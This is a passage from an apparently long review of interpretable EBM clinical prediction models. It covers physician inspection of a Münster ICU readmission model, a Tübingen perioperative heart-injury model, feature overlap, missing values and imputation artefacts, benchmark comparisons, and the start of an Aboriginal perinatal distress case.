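In written comments, the doctors described the shapes they found difficult. Seven comments were about risks that rise and fall with small changes in the feature, and seven were about pair tables with weak colours and no sharp borders. Others were about bins too small to find with the cursor and strange contributions at extreme values. Straight-line relationships were the easiest. The pair tables were pale partly because the researchers had put all the graphs on one scale and most pair contributions were small. Even so, the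 doctors judged statements about pair tables roughly as accurately as statements about single curves.

A real inspection would be harder than this test, because the researchers asked only about bins large enough to see and left out features that made no clinical sense, such as the standard deviation of a coma score.

It is more worrying that the doctors barely agreed on which terms to keep. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. At that level, if half of all votes were to keep a term, two doctors would disagree about half the time. Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors applied different standards. Some kept many terms and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others accepted only graphs that matched what they knew. If a hospital asks one doctor to approve a model, the result may therefore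 depend heavily on which doctor it asks.

### A model small enough to inspect

*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a readmission model based on records from four of the hospital's intensive care units between 2006 and 2019. The data included 15,589 stays that ended with a move to standard care. After 891 of these stays (5.7%), the patient returned to intensive or intermediate care, or died, within three days. The clinicians had asked for a three-day limit because it would cover conditions they could act on before discharge.

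The researchers left out patients whom the hospital could not follow for three days, including those who soon went home or to another institution. They accepted the resulting selection bias to know the outcome of every stay. They also counted some planned returns after further surgery as readmissions, but expected the effect to be small.

An EBM cannot use a series of measurements directly, so the researchers summarised each series in 15 features. These were the median, minimum, maximum, trend and interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values), each over three time windows. In total, 169 variables became 1,423 features. Inspecting every feature's curve at three minutes each would take 71 hours.

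The researchers therefore limited the model to 80 curves and 20 pair tables. A program added terms step by step according to their importance, measured as the average size of their contributions. The researchers then chose the version that predicted best on validation data. It had 80 curves and five pair tables. To smooth the curves, they required at least 200 cases in each bin. The pair tables had at most four bins on each side.

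The five pair tables turned out to be the five most important terms:

| Pair | Share of total importance |
| --- | --- |
| Age × variation in base excess | 4.20% |
| Constipation drugs × white blood cells | 3.52% |
| Blood loss × procalcitonin | 2.57% |
| Haematocrit × blood loss | 2.19% |
| White blood cells × blood loss | 1.87% |

Base excess measures the blood's acid-base balance, procalcitonin rises in bacterial infections, and haematocrit is the proportion of the blood made up of red cells. The most important single curve was for the time since the patient last had a breathing tube, with a share of 1.71%.

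### Four hours of inspection

Three people inspected the model: a senior physician from the intensive care units, a senior physician responsible for the department's data infrastructure, and the model's developer. They first agreed on four grounds for objecting to a term, then discussed all 85 terms in four hours, about three minutes each. They could see a confidence band and a histogram of the patients beside each curve.

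| Objection | Terms with this objection | Of these, removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduces a disparity in health care | 0 | 0 |
| Reflects an artefact of how the data arose | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Cannot be interpreted | 17 | 10 |

The team objected to 33 terms, some for more than one reason. It removed 18 (13 single curves and all five pair tables) and kept the other 15, including seven that contradicted medical knowledge.

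Finding no disparities in the risk curves is weak evidence that the model is fair. A curve for a laboratory value does not show whether some groups of patients received fewer tests or worse care, and sex was not among the final 80 features.

The team's most convincing decision was to remove five curves for partial thromboplastin time (PTT), a test of how quickly blood clots. One curve lowered the predicted risk for patients whose highest PTT in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The team noticed from the histograms that the hospital had measured PTT differently since 2019. The apparent drop in risk was an artefact of the old procedure for heart surgery patients, so it would not apply to future patients.

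As with asthma, checking one patient's record would not have exposed this problem. To find it, someone had to look at many patients at once and know how the hospital ran the test. According to Hegselmann and colleagues, nobody had raised it before the inspection.

Other objections relied more on judgement. One curve raised the risk for a median haematocrit between about 25% and 28.5% but lowered it for values just below that range, although risk should rise as haematocrit falls. Another rose and fell across the range of variation in carbon dioxide pressure, and the team could not interpret this clinically. The paper shows both curves as examples of removed terms, but its full list of terms marks them as kept.

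The age curve stayed in the model although nobody could explain its peak at 60. The curve for breathing tubes also stayed. It assigned a much higher risk to patients who had a tube immediately before discharge. It also assigned a higher risk to patients who had never had a tube than to those whose tube came out between 0.4 and 4.1 days before discharge.

### Did the inspection improve the model?

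The researchers tested each version on the most recent stays, which they had held back from training.

| Model | PR-AUC | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EBM with 1,423 curves | 0.151 | 0.652 |
| EBM with 80 curves | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| EBM with 80 curves and 5 pair tables | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| **EBM after inspection, 67 curves** | **0.119** | **0.680** |
| Gradient boosting, 1,423 features | 0.123 | 0.665 |
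| Logistic regression, 130 features | 0.092 | 0.587 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.095 | 0.594 |
| SAPS II, an existing severity score | 0.084 | 0.607 |

Hegselmann and colleagues describe the effect of the inspection in two ways that seem to conflict. In their discussion, they write that it improved performance, which is true compared with the 85-term model that the team inspected. PR-AUC rose from 0.113 to 0.119 and AUROC from 0.646 to 0.680. In their results, they write that PR-AUC fell and AUROC rose compared with a model that used all the single curves. This description fits only the model with 1,423 curves, and most of the difference from that model comes from the automatic selection before the inspection.

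Comparing the inspected model with the 80-curve model is more informative. An EBM fits its pair tables after its curves, so deleting the five tables should give back roughly the 80-curve model. The inspected model had almost the same AUROC (0.680 against 0.681) but a lower PR-AUC (0.119 against 0.130), so removing the 13 single curves seems to have reduced accuracy slightly. The improvement over the 85-term model therefore came from dropping the pair tables. The test scores would have supported that decision even without physician review.

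These differences are all small compared with the uncertainty. The standard deviation of the PR-AUC across five splits of the data was about 0.02, nearly twice the fall from 0.130 to 0.119. The scores also do not show the effect of removing the PTT curves separately from that of removing the other eight. Removing a curve based on an outdated measurement is sensible even if the score falls slightly, but the case for removal is weaker when the only reason is that the team could not interpret the curve.

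The inspected EBM performed about as well as gradient boosting, a black-box model that used all 1,423 features. It clearly did better than logistic regression, although the researchers had limited that model to 130 features so that it would take about as much effort to inspect as the EBM. This supports the claim that a readable model can match a black box on tabular clinical data.

None of the models predicted very well, however. At the rate in the Münster data, 57 of every 1,000 patients who leave intensive care return or die within three days. The inspected EBM would have to flag about 260 of the 1,000 to catch half of those 57, and about 560 to catch 80%. Hegselmann and colleagues attribute the weak performance to the limited quality of the data and the difficulty of the task, and they note that only a few readmissions are preventable.

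### The test in Boston

For an external test, the researchers used 19,108 stays from MIMIC-IV, the newest version of the Boston database, where they could reconstruct 66 of the inspected model's 67 features. The EBM achieved a PR-AUC of 0.221 and an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.232 and 0.772 for gradient boosting. The researchers had resampled the data to remove the difference in outcome rates between the two datasets, so a higher rate in MIMIC-IV cannot explain the better PR-AUC there.

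The researchers retrained both models on the Boston data, so the test shows that the chosen features and the method work at a second hospital, but not how the Münster model would perform there. Retraining also produced 66 new curves. The Münster physicians approved their own age curve, but the Boston age curve could have a different shape, so a hospital that retrains the model would need to inspect the new curves itself.

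Hegselmann and colleagues attribute the higher scores mainly to better data, but they did not analyse the reasons in depth. Deaths also made up about a fifth of the Boston cases, compared with 4% in Münster, and deaths may be easier to predict than readmissions.

### What made the inspection difficult

The team struggled most with deciding when a problem was serious enough to remove a term, since most terms had at least a trace of one. They decided to remove a term if the problem was clearly present and affected a range of values with many patients. This rule explains why they kept the age curve despite its odd peak, but "clearly" and "many" leave a great deal to judgement. The researchers expect another team to make different choices. The twelve doctors' near-zero agreement in 2020 suggests the same, though those doctors voted separately, while the inspection team could discuss each case.

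Judging one feature at a time also felt unnatural to the physicians. At the bedside they combine many measurements with the patient's history, whereas a curve shows one feature across the whole cohort. If a patient's white blood cell count is high on the day of discharge, a doctor would want to know whether it was higher the day before and whether the patient takes steroids, which can raise it. The curve assigns that count the same contribution regardless of the answers.

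A later model from Leiden University Medical Center uses rules instead of single-feature curves. Leiden Bio Science Park's *LUMC develops explainable AI to help decide when ICU patients are ready* explains that these independent rules sort patients into five groups, each with its own risk profile. One profile covers patients whose white blood cell count rises sharply in the last 24 hours. The Münster team had removed its curve for the three-day trend in the same count. The two decisions do not contradict each other, because the time windows differ, but a pattern that one team rejects may still be useful in another model.

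The Münster team also noticed that its members tended to invent explanations, without clear evidence, for the curves they saw. This is a serious weakness, because physicians can usually think of some reason why a risk might rise or fall. If a plausible explanation is enough to keep a curve, they will reject only the curves that nobody can explain. Physicians could guard against this by sketching the curve they expect before they see the real one. The team agreed in advance on its grounds for objection, but not on the expected shapes.

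When a curve was hard to read, the team tended to trust that the algorithm had found something useful. This works against the purpose of the inspection, because physicians are least able to vouch for terms they cannot read. Seven of the 17 terms they could not interpret stayed in the model. The developer's presence may have strengthened this tendency, although the team also needed the developer to explain the features.

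Many of the features were unfamiliar. Doctors know what a potassium of 6 means, but few have a feeling for the interquartile range of base excess over three days. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest letting clinicians choose understandable features before training. They also recommend defining exactly how the hospital will use the model, which would make it easier to judge which curves are harmful.

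Overlapping features also make it harder to remove a misleading effect. The model had four curves for body temperature, and the team removed two of them. If those two contained a misleading effect, the other two may still carry part of it, just as the wheezing term may carry part of the asthma effect. In the 2020 study, Hegselmann and colleagues had the same problem with a coma score whose total and components all had separate curves, and concluded that such curves have to be read together. Removing the PTT curves was safer in this respect because the team removed all five.

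The automatic selection may also have obscured misleading patterns by dropping features that would have exposed them to the physicians. The pneumonia researchers, for example, could spot the asthma effect because asthma had its own graph.

### Pair tables that doctors can read but not judge

The two Münster studies gave doctors different tasks, which may explain why their findings on pair terms seem to conflict. In 2020, doctors answered questions about pair tables roughly as well as questions about single curves, and they could mostly find the answers in the graph. In the 2022 inspection, the physicians had to decide whether a pattern made medical sense, and the team rejected every pair table as impossible to interpret.

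In the table for age and variation in base excess, patients over 71.5 had a high risk if their base excess had varied a lot. Patients between 59.5 and 71.5 had a slightly higher risk if it had varied little, and patients under 59.5 had a lower risk however much it had varied. The table is easy to follow, but the team had no expectation to compare it with because doctors do not normally combine these two features.

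Part of that table was an effect of age alone rather than an interaction. Every row of a purified table averages zero, but this table had a whole row of lower risks for younger patients. Purification would have moved the age effect to the age curve and left the physicians with a smaller pattern to judge. Deleting an unpurified table removes the single-feature effect along with the interaction. Developers should therefore purify pair tables before physicians inspect them.

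Evidence from outside medicine also suggests that pair tables are hard to use. Only a few participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for end users, correctly interpreted a heatmap of two features. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022), which introduces a different kind of GAM, also reports that modelling interactions trades some readability for accuracy.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes models that may be easier to read. They have several curves per feature, each of which applies under a stated condition. For example, one age curve might apply to patients with a stable base excess and another to those whose base excess varied. In a test, 25 people, from novices to experts, did significantly better on realistic tasks with these curves than with heatmaps. They still answered only 54% of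 the questions correctly, and the test measured whether they could read the graphs, but reading them was not the main obstacle in Münster.

Koike instead simplifies the tables by allowing each pair of features only one smooth peak or valley. On bicycle rental data, where interactions are strong, this model had an error of 66, compared with 100 for an EBM without pairs and 49 for an EBM with pairs. When identifying diabetes from health survey data on 70,692 people, the simplified model had an AUROC of 0.824. An EBM with pairs had an AUROC of 0.831, and leaving the pairs out lowered it only to 0.829.

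A clinical team could reasonably start without pair terms and add them only if they clearly improve predictions on held-out patients. A term's importance is a poor guide to whether it improves predictions. The five pair tables in the Münster model were the most important terms because they changed the predictions most, yet the model predicted worse with them.

Some teams already leave out pairwise interactions to keep the contributions simple. *Pre-Deployment Audit of Actionability and Equity in Severe Tooth Loss Prediction* examines how changing individual features would alter a person's predicted risk. An earlier model for the same outcome allowed interactions, but the researchers trained a new EBM for the audit with 19 features and no interactions, so that they could trace each change in risk to a single feature.

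Leaving pairs out can weaken a model when the signal lies in the combination of two features, as it did in the chronic fatigue data. In such cases, clinicians could name pairs that they already consider together, such as potassium and kidney function. They would then have an expectation to compare with the table. The Münster team had no such expectation for any of its five pairs.

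## Heart injury after surgery: accuracy, overlapping tests and missing values

The Münster team cut 1,423 features to 80 before its physicians looked at any curves. *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery* (Sailer, Sari-Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) describes an EBM built at the University Hospital of Tübingen, also in Germany, to estimate before an operation the risk of heart muscle damage afterwards. The model uses several overlapping summaries of each blood test and learns from missing tests as well as from results. Both choices affect what a feature's contribution means.

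This damage, called perioperative myocardial injury, often causes no symptoms, so doctors find it by measuring troponin after the operation. The Tübingen data covered 9,824 non-cardiac operations between 2014 and 2023, and an injury followed 2,804 of them (28.5%). Of the patients with an injury, 16.4% died in hospital, compared with 4.4% of those without one. The researchers trained their models on operations up to 2021 and tested them on those from 2022 and 2023. This is more realistic than a random split, because a hospital applies a model to patients who come after the ones in the training data.

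The researchers counted any troponin result above the normal limit after surgery as a heart injury, even if the level had not risen since before the operation. Some of this damage probably predates the surgery. Among patients with an injury who had a high-sensitivity troponin test beforehand, the average result on that earlier test was 629 ng/L, compared with a normal limit of 40. A few extreme values could produce such an average, but the model may partly predict who already has a raised troponin.

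### Results on later patients

| Model | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EBM | 0.730 | 0.173 |
| Random forest | 0.703 | 0.181 |
| XGBoost | 0.698 | 0.196 |
| Logistic regression | 0.665 | 0.204 |
| Modified Revised Cardiac Risk Index | 0.524 | |

At the chosen threshold, the EBM found 63.5% of the injuries, and 43.2% of the patients it flagged had one. Because the EBM trains slowly, the researchers tried only 10 combinations of settings for it, compared with 50 for each of the other models, but it still did best.

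The Revised Cardiac Risk Index, a short checklist that anaesthetists use before surgery, had an AUROC of 0.524, which is close to guessing. But the comparison with the EBM looks unfair. The checklist found 9.3% of the injuries and correctly cleared 95.5% of the other patients, and the average of those two figures is exactly 52.4%. A test with only two possible results has an AUROC equal to that average, so the researchers seem to have reduced the checklist to "high" or "low" before measuring it, while the EBM kept its full range of probabilities. They also left out one checklist item, insulin use, and took the others from billing codes. In an outside study they cite, the original index had an AUROC of 0.60 in vascular surgery. The paper's average precision figures also appear to come from yes-or-no predictions, so they are not comparable with PR-AUCs from other studies.

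The EBM's lead over random forest is less certain than the paper suggests. The paper reports a 95% interval of 0.720 to 0.740 for the EBM, but based on the paper's counts, the test set had about 2,400 operations, which should give an interval roughly twice as wide. The researchers trained five versions of each model, and treating the five sets of predictions for the same patients as independent would explain the difference.

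The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Giving every patient the same risk of 27%, roughly the share injured in the test period, would score about 0.20. Logistic regression and XGBoost did no better or barely better, because they overestimated medium and high risks. The EBM and random forest were the best calibrated. There were too few patients at the highest predicted risks to judge any model well in that range.

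### Fewer troponin tests, and slightly fewer injuries found

The researchers also estimated how many troponin tests the model could avoid. They assumed that each high-risk patient gets one test before surgery and two afterwards. Under European guidelines, 2,091 patients from the test period would have been classified as high-risk, requiring 6,273 tests. The EBM classified 1,711 as high-risk, which would have required 5,133 tests, or 18.2% fewer.

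The EBM strategy would test 380 fewer patients than the guidelines, but it would also find about 28 fewer injuries, a loss the paper doesn't calculate. Injuries occurred in 28.6% of the guideline group (about 598 patients) and 33.3% of the EBM group (about 570), so the EBM strategy would find one fewer injury for about every 14 patients spared testing. A hospital might accept that, but it could also reduce testing by applying the guidelines less strictly, and the paper doesn't compare the two approaches at equal numbers of tests. The guideline group is also approximate, because the researchers had no codes for the cardiac risk of an operation and used its overall death rate in national billing data instead.

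### Only patients whom doctors chose to test

The hospital recorded 296,928 surgical stays in those years, but the study could use only the 3.3% with a troponin test after surgery. The tested patients were older (63 years on average, compared with 57) and twice as likely to have had high-risk surgery. The model therefore estimates the risk of injury among patients doctors would test, which can be very different from the risk among all surgical patients.

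In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young, healthy people having minor operations, 20 have an alarming heart tracing during surgery. Doctors measure troponin in those 20 and find that 6 have a heart injury. Another 10 injuries among the 980 untested patients go unnoticed. The true risk in the group is 1.6%, but the training data contain only the 20 tested patients, of whom 30% had an injury. A model limited to information from before surgery cannot use the heart tracing, so it estimates a 30% risk for young, healthy people having minor operations.

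Sailer and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that the model is not a universal screening tool. They also argue that its stable calibration suggests it learned real signs of risk and not just doctors' testing habits. Stable calibration is weak evidence for this, because they could check it only among tested patients. A study would need to measure troponin in everyone, or in a random sample, before the model is applied more widely.

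### EBMs against boosted trees and foundation models

It is somewhat unusual for an EBM to beat XGBoost by 0.03. In the TabArena benchmark, Erickson and colleagues rated models with the Elo system from chess. A default random forest has 1,000 points, and a model with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of comparisons. The ratings below are for tuned models, each averaged over several versions.

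| Model | Elo | Expected to beat the EBM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 80% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,489 | 76% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,446 | 71% |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 1,414 | 67% |
| EBM | 1,292 | |

Elo ratings show how often a model wins but not by how much. On average, the best model for a dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUROC, so if an EBM had an AUROC of 0.80, the best model would typically reach about 0.83.

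TabPFNv2 is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of tables. It reads a hospital's training rows together with a new patient's row and predicts the outcome directly. Its rating is too low in one respect, because the benchmark substituted a random forest's results on the larger datasets, where TabPFNv2 could not run.

Foundation models have since moved ahead. In the November 2026 ranking of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026), the untuned foundation model TabICLv2 leads tuned LightGBM by 150 points, so it should win about 70% of the time. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) places a newer model first. The lead is smaller or absent on some clinical data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 with XGBoost on eight health datasets. TabPFN-3 did better on small tables, such as one on heart disease (0.901 against 0.885), but XGBoost did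 better on two large intensive care databases, MIMIC (0.819 against 0.792) and eICU (0.792 against 0.759).

In clinical studies that include an EBM, the differences in accuracy between models are mostly small. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (Van Ness, Bosschieter and colleagues, 2023) used the records of 363,398 patients. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared models on ten datasets, six of them medical. One of the EBM's developers was on the team for the 2020 paper.

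| Study | Outcome | EBM | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sailer and colleagues | Heart injury after surgery | 0.730 | 0.698 | 0.665 |
| Van Ness and colleagues | Heart failure | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.814 |
| Chang and colleagues | Death from pneumonia | 0.853 | 0.848 | 0.837 |
| Chang and colleagues | Death in intensive care (MIMIC-II) | 0.834 | 0.847 | 0.793 |
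| Chang and colleagues | Death in intensive care (MIMIC-III) | 0.812 | 0.820 | 0.785 |

On MIMIC-II, a random forest reached 0.860, so a hospital that insisted on the EBM there would give up about 0.026.

When the features predict the outcome poorly, the choice of model hardly matters. In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) predicted death within a year of a heart transplant, using data from 50,356 recipients. Like the Tübingen team, they tested on the most recent years. The EBM had an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.645 for an ordinary GAM and 0.619 to 0.646 for five other models, including XGBoost and a neural network. The EBM used 42 terms, 20 of them pairs of features, while the GAM used 22 terms and no pairs.

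A hospital choosing a model should therefore expect an EBM to perform nearly as well as boosted trees on its own records. It should also include a foundation model in the comparison, which the Tübingen study did not do, particularly if it has only a few thousand patients.

### One blood test in ten columns

One type of blood test can provide ten features in the Tübingen model. The researchers divided the week before surgery into two windows, the last two days and the five days before that. For each window they calculated the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation, and the change from the first result to the last. If a patient had only one haemoglobin test in a window, the mean, minimum and maximum are the same number.

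To see what this does to contributions, suppose that two columns, labelled "mean" and "minimum", hold the same haemoglobin value for every patient, and that a low value should add 0.6 to the score. Any of these models would do:

| Model | Mean haemoglobin | Minimum haemoglobin | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| B | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| C | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| D | +1.0 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

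There are infinitely many others. If the two curves are f₁ and f₂, adding any function h to one and subtracting it from the other leaves every prediction unchanged:

(f₁(x) + h(x)) + (f₂(x) − h(x)) = f₁(x) + f₂(x)

More data cannot show which version is correct, because they all predict the same risk for every possible patient. Each version's contributions are faithful to how it calculates that risk. But a doctor reading model D would see that a low minimum haemoglobin lowers the predicted risk, and might reject the model even though its overall use of haemoglobin is sensible.

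The training procedure determines which version the doctor sees. An EBM that updates the columns strictly in turn ends up close to model B. At learning rate λ, each step removes a fraction λ of the remaining effect, so the first column's final share is 1/(2−λ) and the second's is (1−λ)/(2−λ). At a rate of 0.015, the shares are 50.4% and 49.6%. A greedy procedure, which always updates the most useful column, can give nearly all of the effect to one of two nearly identical columns, as in model A. The Tübingen team used version 0.4.4 of InterpretML, which predates the switch to mostly greedy steps.

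Some patients in the Tübingen data had several tests in the same window, so the columns are not exact copies of each other. Those patients provide some evidence about whether the mean or the minimum matters more. If there are few of them, the split between the columns depends heavily on chance.

Splitting an effect across several columns also makes it look smaller. Ten haemoglobin columns with +0.06 each add as much to the score as one column with +0.6, but a chart of the largest contributions might show none of them. Age has only one column, so its effect isn't split. It ranks first in the study's list of important features, which averages over the EBM and the three comparison models. Further down, the list includes pairs of overlapping measurements: kidney filtration rate and urea, total and ionised calcium, haemoglobin and the red cell count. The order of such a list is therefore weak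 evidence of which part of the body matters most.

A simple remedy is to add up all the contributions from one kind of test and show the total, with the separate columns available on request. The total is +0.6 in all four models above. Developers have to add the contributions with their signs before measuring importance. If they dropped the signs before adding, model D's haemoglobin would count as 1.4 instead of 0.6.

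To see how the risk would change if a patient's haemoglobin were normal, a doctor has to change all the haemoglobin columns together. In model B, changing only the mean would show half the effect.

Van Ness and colleagues instead removed most of the overlap before training. Their records had 1,590 features, and they point out that a test's average and last value tend to share importance. They used a program called ControlBurn, which builds many small decision trees, discards as many as it can without losing much accuracy, and keeps the features in the trees that remain. An EBM with 50 of these features had an AUROC of 0.834, and one with 10 had an AUROC of 0.823. ControlBurn did not select sex or race. The researchers suggest that these may add little information about heart failure once the other features are known, but other features may also carry the same information, as wheezing can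 for asthma.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

Chang and colleagues found this problem even without copied columns. They trained GAMs in nine ways, including splines, an ordinary EBM without pairwise terms and a greedy version of the EBM. The four best methods had average AUROCs within 0.002 of one another.

Their most striking example uses records on 6,172 defendants in Florida, with six features, from the debate over the COMPAS score. The greedy EBM showed almost no effect of race on the chance of another arrest, while splines showed a strong one, even though the two had similar AUROCs (0.745 and 0.743). In a model trained with another method, the length of a defendant's jail stay had no effect on risk, while in the spline model risk rose steeply with it. Anyone who trained only one of these models could read its curves correctly and still draw a conclusion that conflicts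 with the curves of an equally accurate model.

This complicates Rudin's argument that when many models are equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple. Several simple models can be equally accurate and still disagree, and we can't tell from their accuracy which one to believe.

A greedy EBM can use features correlated with race and leave its race curve almost flat, so the flat curve here did not show that race was irrelevant. The ordinary EBM spreads the effect over more features, including race. The greedy version also predicted less accurately for some minorities. Its error was 0.5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants, though that group had only 31 people, so the figure is weak evidence by itself. In a larger dataset on incomes, the increase was 5% overall and 19% for 271 people in the smallest racial group.

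InterpretML's current default is closer to the greedy version in this respect. A team that wants to use its curves to find bias could train the model both ways and see which curves change.

The researchers also tested whether GAMs recover known curves. They kept real patients' features, generated new outcomes from a chosen model, and measured how closely each method reproduced that model's curves. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with a higher score meaning a closer match in the worst case. The EBM averaged 38, compared with 52 for a GAM made from XGBoost and 35 for splines. The best method depended on the data. Splines did well when the true curves were smooth and badly when they had jumps, while EBMs had more trouble with smooth curves. In one test, the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, but the tree-based models learned a drop at 175 mmHg and a jump at 225.

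Those are two of the places where real intensive care data show dips that Chang and colleagues attribute to treatment thresholds. Their explanation is plausible, but the test shows that a dip in an EBM's curve can come from the method itself. A reviewer relying on such a detail should check whether it also appears in another kind of GAM. A rise in risk with age that appears in splines, boosted trees and an EBM is much safer to rely on than a notch that appears in only one of them.

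### A contribution for "not measured"

Many patients in Tübingen did not have every blood test. The researchers dropped laboratory features that were missing for more than 80% of patients. In the remaining features, they replaced each missing value with −999 for every model except logistic regression. No real result is that low, so the EBM can put −999 in its own bin and learn a contribution for it, as it does for a high potassium level.

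An invented model with one blood test shows what this contribution captures:

| Result | Patients | Share with an injury | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not measured | 600 | 20% | −0.37 |
| Normal | 240 | 25% | −0.08 |
| Abnormal | 160 | 62.5% | +1.52 |

Patients without the test have the lowest risk because doctors tend to skip tests for people who seem well. The −0.37 reflects that judgement, which can be useful information. The logistic regression model in Tübingen lacked this information because the researchers replaced missing values with estimates, and this may explain part of its lower AUROC.

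The contribution is harder to interpret for an individual patient. If a doctor orders the test and it comes back normal, the score rises by 0.29 and the estimated risk goes from 20% to 25%. The estimate is accurate for past patients, because doctors had a reason to test those who got a normal result. But if the hospital starts testing everyone, a normal result will no longer imply that a doctor had such a reason, and the model will overestimate the risk of the newly tested patients.

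Overlapping columns complicate this further. If a patient had no haemoglobin test in a window, all five summaries for that window are −999, making the five columns identical for that patient. A heatmap might then show five pale blue cells for one missing test. A single cell labelled "not measured" would be clearer.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, used EBMs to investigate why values are missing. They trained the models on an intensive care database to predict whether a patient had a result for a given test. For sodium, the predictions were almost perfect, and the most important feature was whether the patient had a bilirubin result, because the large laboratory panel that includes bilirubin always includes sodium. A missing urea result was more likely when the patient's temperature was normal, which suggests that doctors saw less need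 for a blood test.

Chen and colleagues also returned to the pneumonia database, which stored normal and missing heart rates as zero. The EBM gave patients with a zero a contribution of −0.04. It gave the empty range from 38 to 125 a contribution of +0.22, carried over from the abnormal rates on either side. If a hospital recorded a healthy pulse of 75 instead of zero, the model would raise the patient's predicted odds of death by 30%. Chen and colleagues corrected the curve by lowering the contribution across that range to −0.04.

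### When someone fills in the gaps

Many analysts use imputation, which means filling in missing values with estimates instead of a code. The simplest estimate is the average of the measured values. In the intensive care data, 60% of patients had no P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. Doctors usually skip this measurement when a patient's circulation and breathing seem good, so the patients without it were mostly low-risk. But someone had given all of them the average, about 324, which is worryingly low because healthy lungs give higher values.

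The EBM's curve therefore has a deep notch at 324. The model predicts well for patients with filled-in values, so its overall accuracy barely drops. But it gives a patient whose measured ratio is 324 the low risk of a healthy person, and a patient slightly above or below a much higher risk. Editing the curve cannot solve this, because patients with measured and filled-in values are at the same point but need different contributions. The developers have to go back to the data, mark the missing values and train the model again. Chang and colleagues show that splines could not form the notch for the same feature. The splines bent between 300 and 600 instead and underestimated the risk of patients with measured values across that whole range.

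More sophisticated imputation can make the error harder to see. Chen and colleagues tried MissForest, which predicts each missing value from the patient's other features, and a method that copies values from similar patients. Both rely on patients who had the measurement, most of whom were ill, so they gave healthy patients ratios well below the probable true values. The filled-in values were spread across the range from 0 to 800 and lowered the predicted risk for ill patients throughout it, so there was no single notch for a reviewer to notice.

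Chen and colleagues detected notches automatically by measuring how sharply each curve bends at the feature's average and comparing this with bends elsewhere. This method flagged 4 of 13 continuous features, including one whose notch they had missed by eye. It cannot find damage that imputation has spread over a wide range. They suggest addressing such damage by giving imputed values a separate part of the scale during training, so that the EBM fits one curve for measured patients and another for the rest.

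Chen and colleagues also propose a test of whether values are missing purely by chance. If they are, patients with missing values should be average, and the centred contribution for "missing" should be near zero. The test divides that contribution by its standard error. They say that it identifies chance gaps more reliably than the standard method, Little's test, when 20% or 30% of values are missing. Their own simulations are less favourable. At the usual 5% level, a good test should give about 5% false alarms. Little's test gave 6% to 7% and detected every case in which the gaps depended on other features. The new test gave only 0.5% but missed about 11% of those cases, so it is more conservative but not more accurate. Its advantage is that a reader can see the result on the curve.

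A single code for "missing" may also combine people whose data are missing for different reasons. In American birth records, some fathers declined to state their education, and for others the form did not ask. The EBM assigned a slightly higher risk of infant death to births in the first group and a slightly lower risk to those in the second. The second group came from areas that still used an old form, so it was shrinking every year, and its contribution would soon apply to very few births.

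Values can also be missing because hospital software runs too early. The Tübingen team plans a system that recalculates each patient's risk daily or on request. If it runs before the laboratory has reported, the model will receive −999 for pending tests and treat them like tests that doctors considered unnecessary. In the invented model above, a patient with an abnormal result would have an estimated risk of 20% before the result arrives and 62.5% afterward. The software could prevent this by marking ordered tests as pending and withholding the estimate until the results arrive.

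## Distress in pregnancy: contributions as prompts for a conversation

The cases so far used contributions to check a model or a prediction. In *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI*, Wang, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026), a team in Western Australia, present an EBM whose contributions are meant to prompt a conversation between a midwife and a pregnant woman or new mother. They trained it on the answers of 288 Aboriginal mothers to estimate whether a woman has high psychological distress.

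### Why a single score was not enough

The answers come from the pilot of Baby Coming You Ready, a digital assessment that Aboriginal women, Elders, researchers and midwives designed together. *Understanding perinatal vulnerabilities* (Ratajczak, Reibel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the woman holds the tablet and chooses the images that best match her life, while the midwife sits beside her and asks follow-up questions. The questions cover worries as well as strengths such as family and culture.

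Conventional screening focuses on risks. Aboriginal women have reported feeling judged by it and fearing that child protection services will take their children. Until the 1970s, Australian policies systematically removed Aboriginal children from their families.

Some midwives and managers in the pilot were unsure how to use the broader assessment and often relied on a single risk score to decide on care and referrals. But two women with the same score may need very different help if one has a supportive family and the other does not.

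An older Western Australian tool, which uses no AI, provides some evidence that a conversation improves on a score. Marley, Kotz and colleagues (2017), in *Validity and Acceptability of Kimberley Mum's Mood Scale*, tested a questionnaire followed by a guided conversation about the woman's life. General practitioners who did not know the results then assessed 91 of the women and diagnosed anxiety or depression in 23.

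| | Questionnaire score alone | Score and conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women with a disorder whom the midwife flagged | 20 of 23 | 19 of 23 |
| Women without a disorder whom the midwife flagged | 17 of 68 | 9 of 68 |

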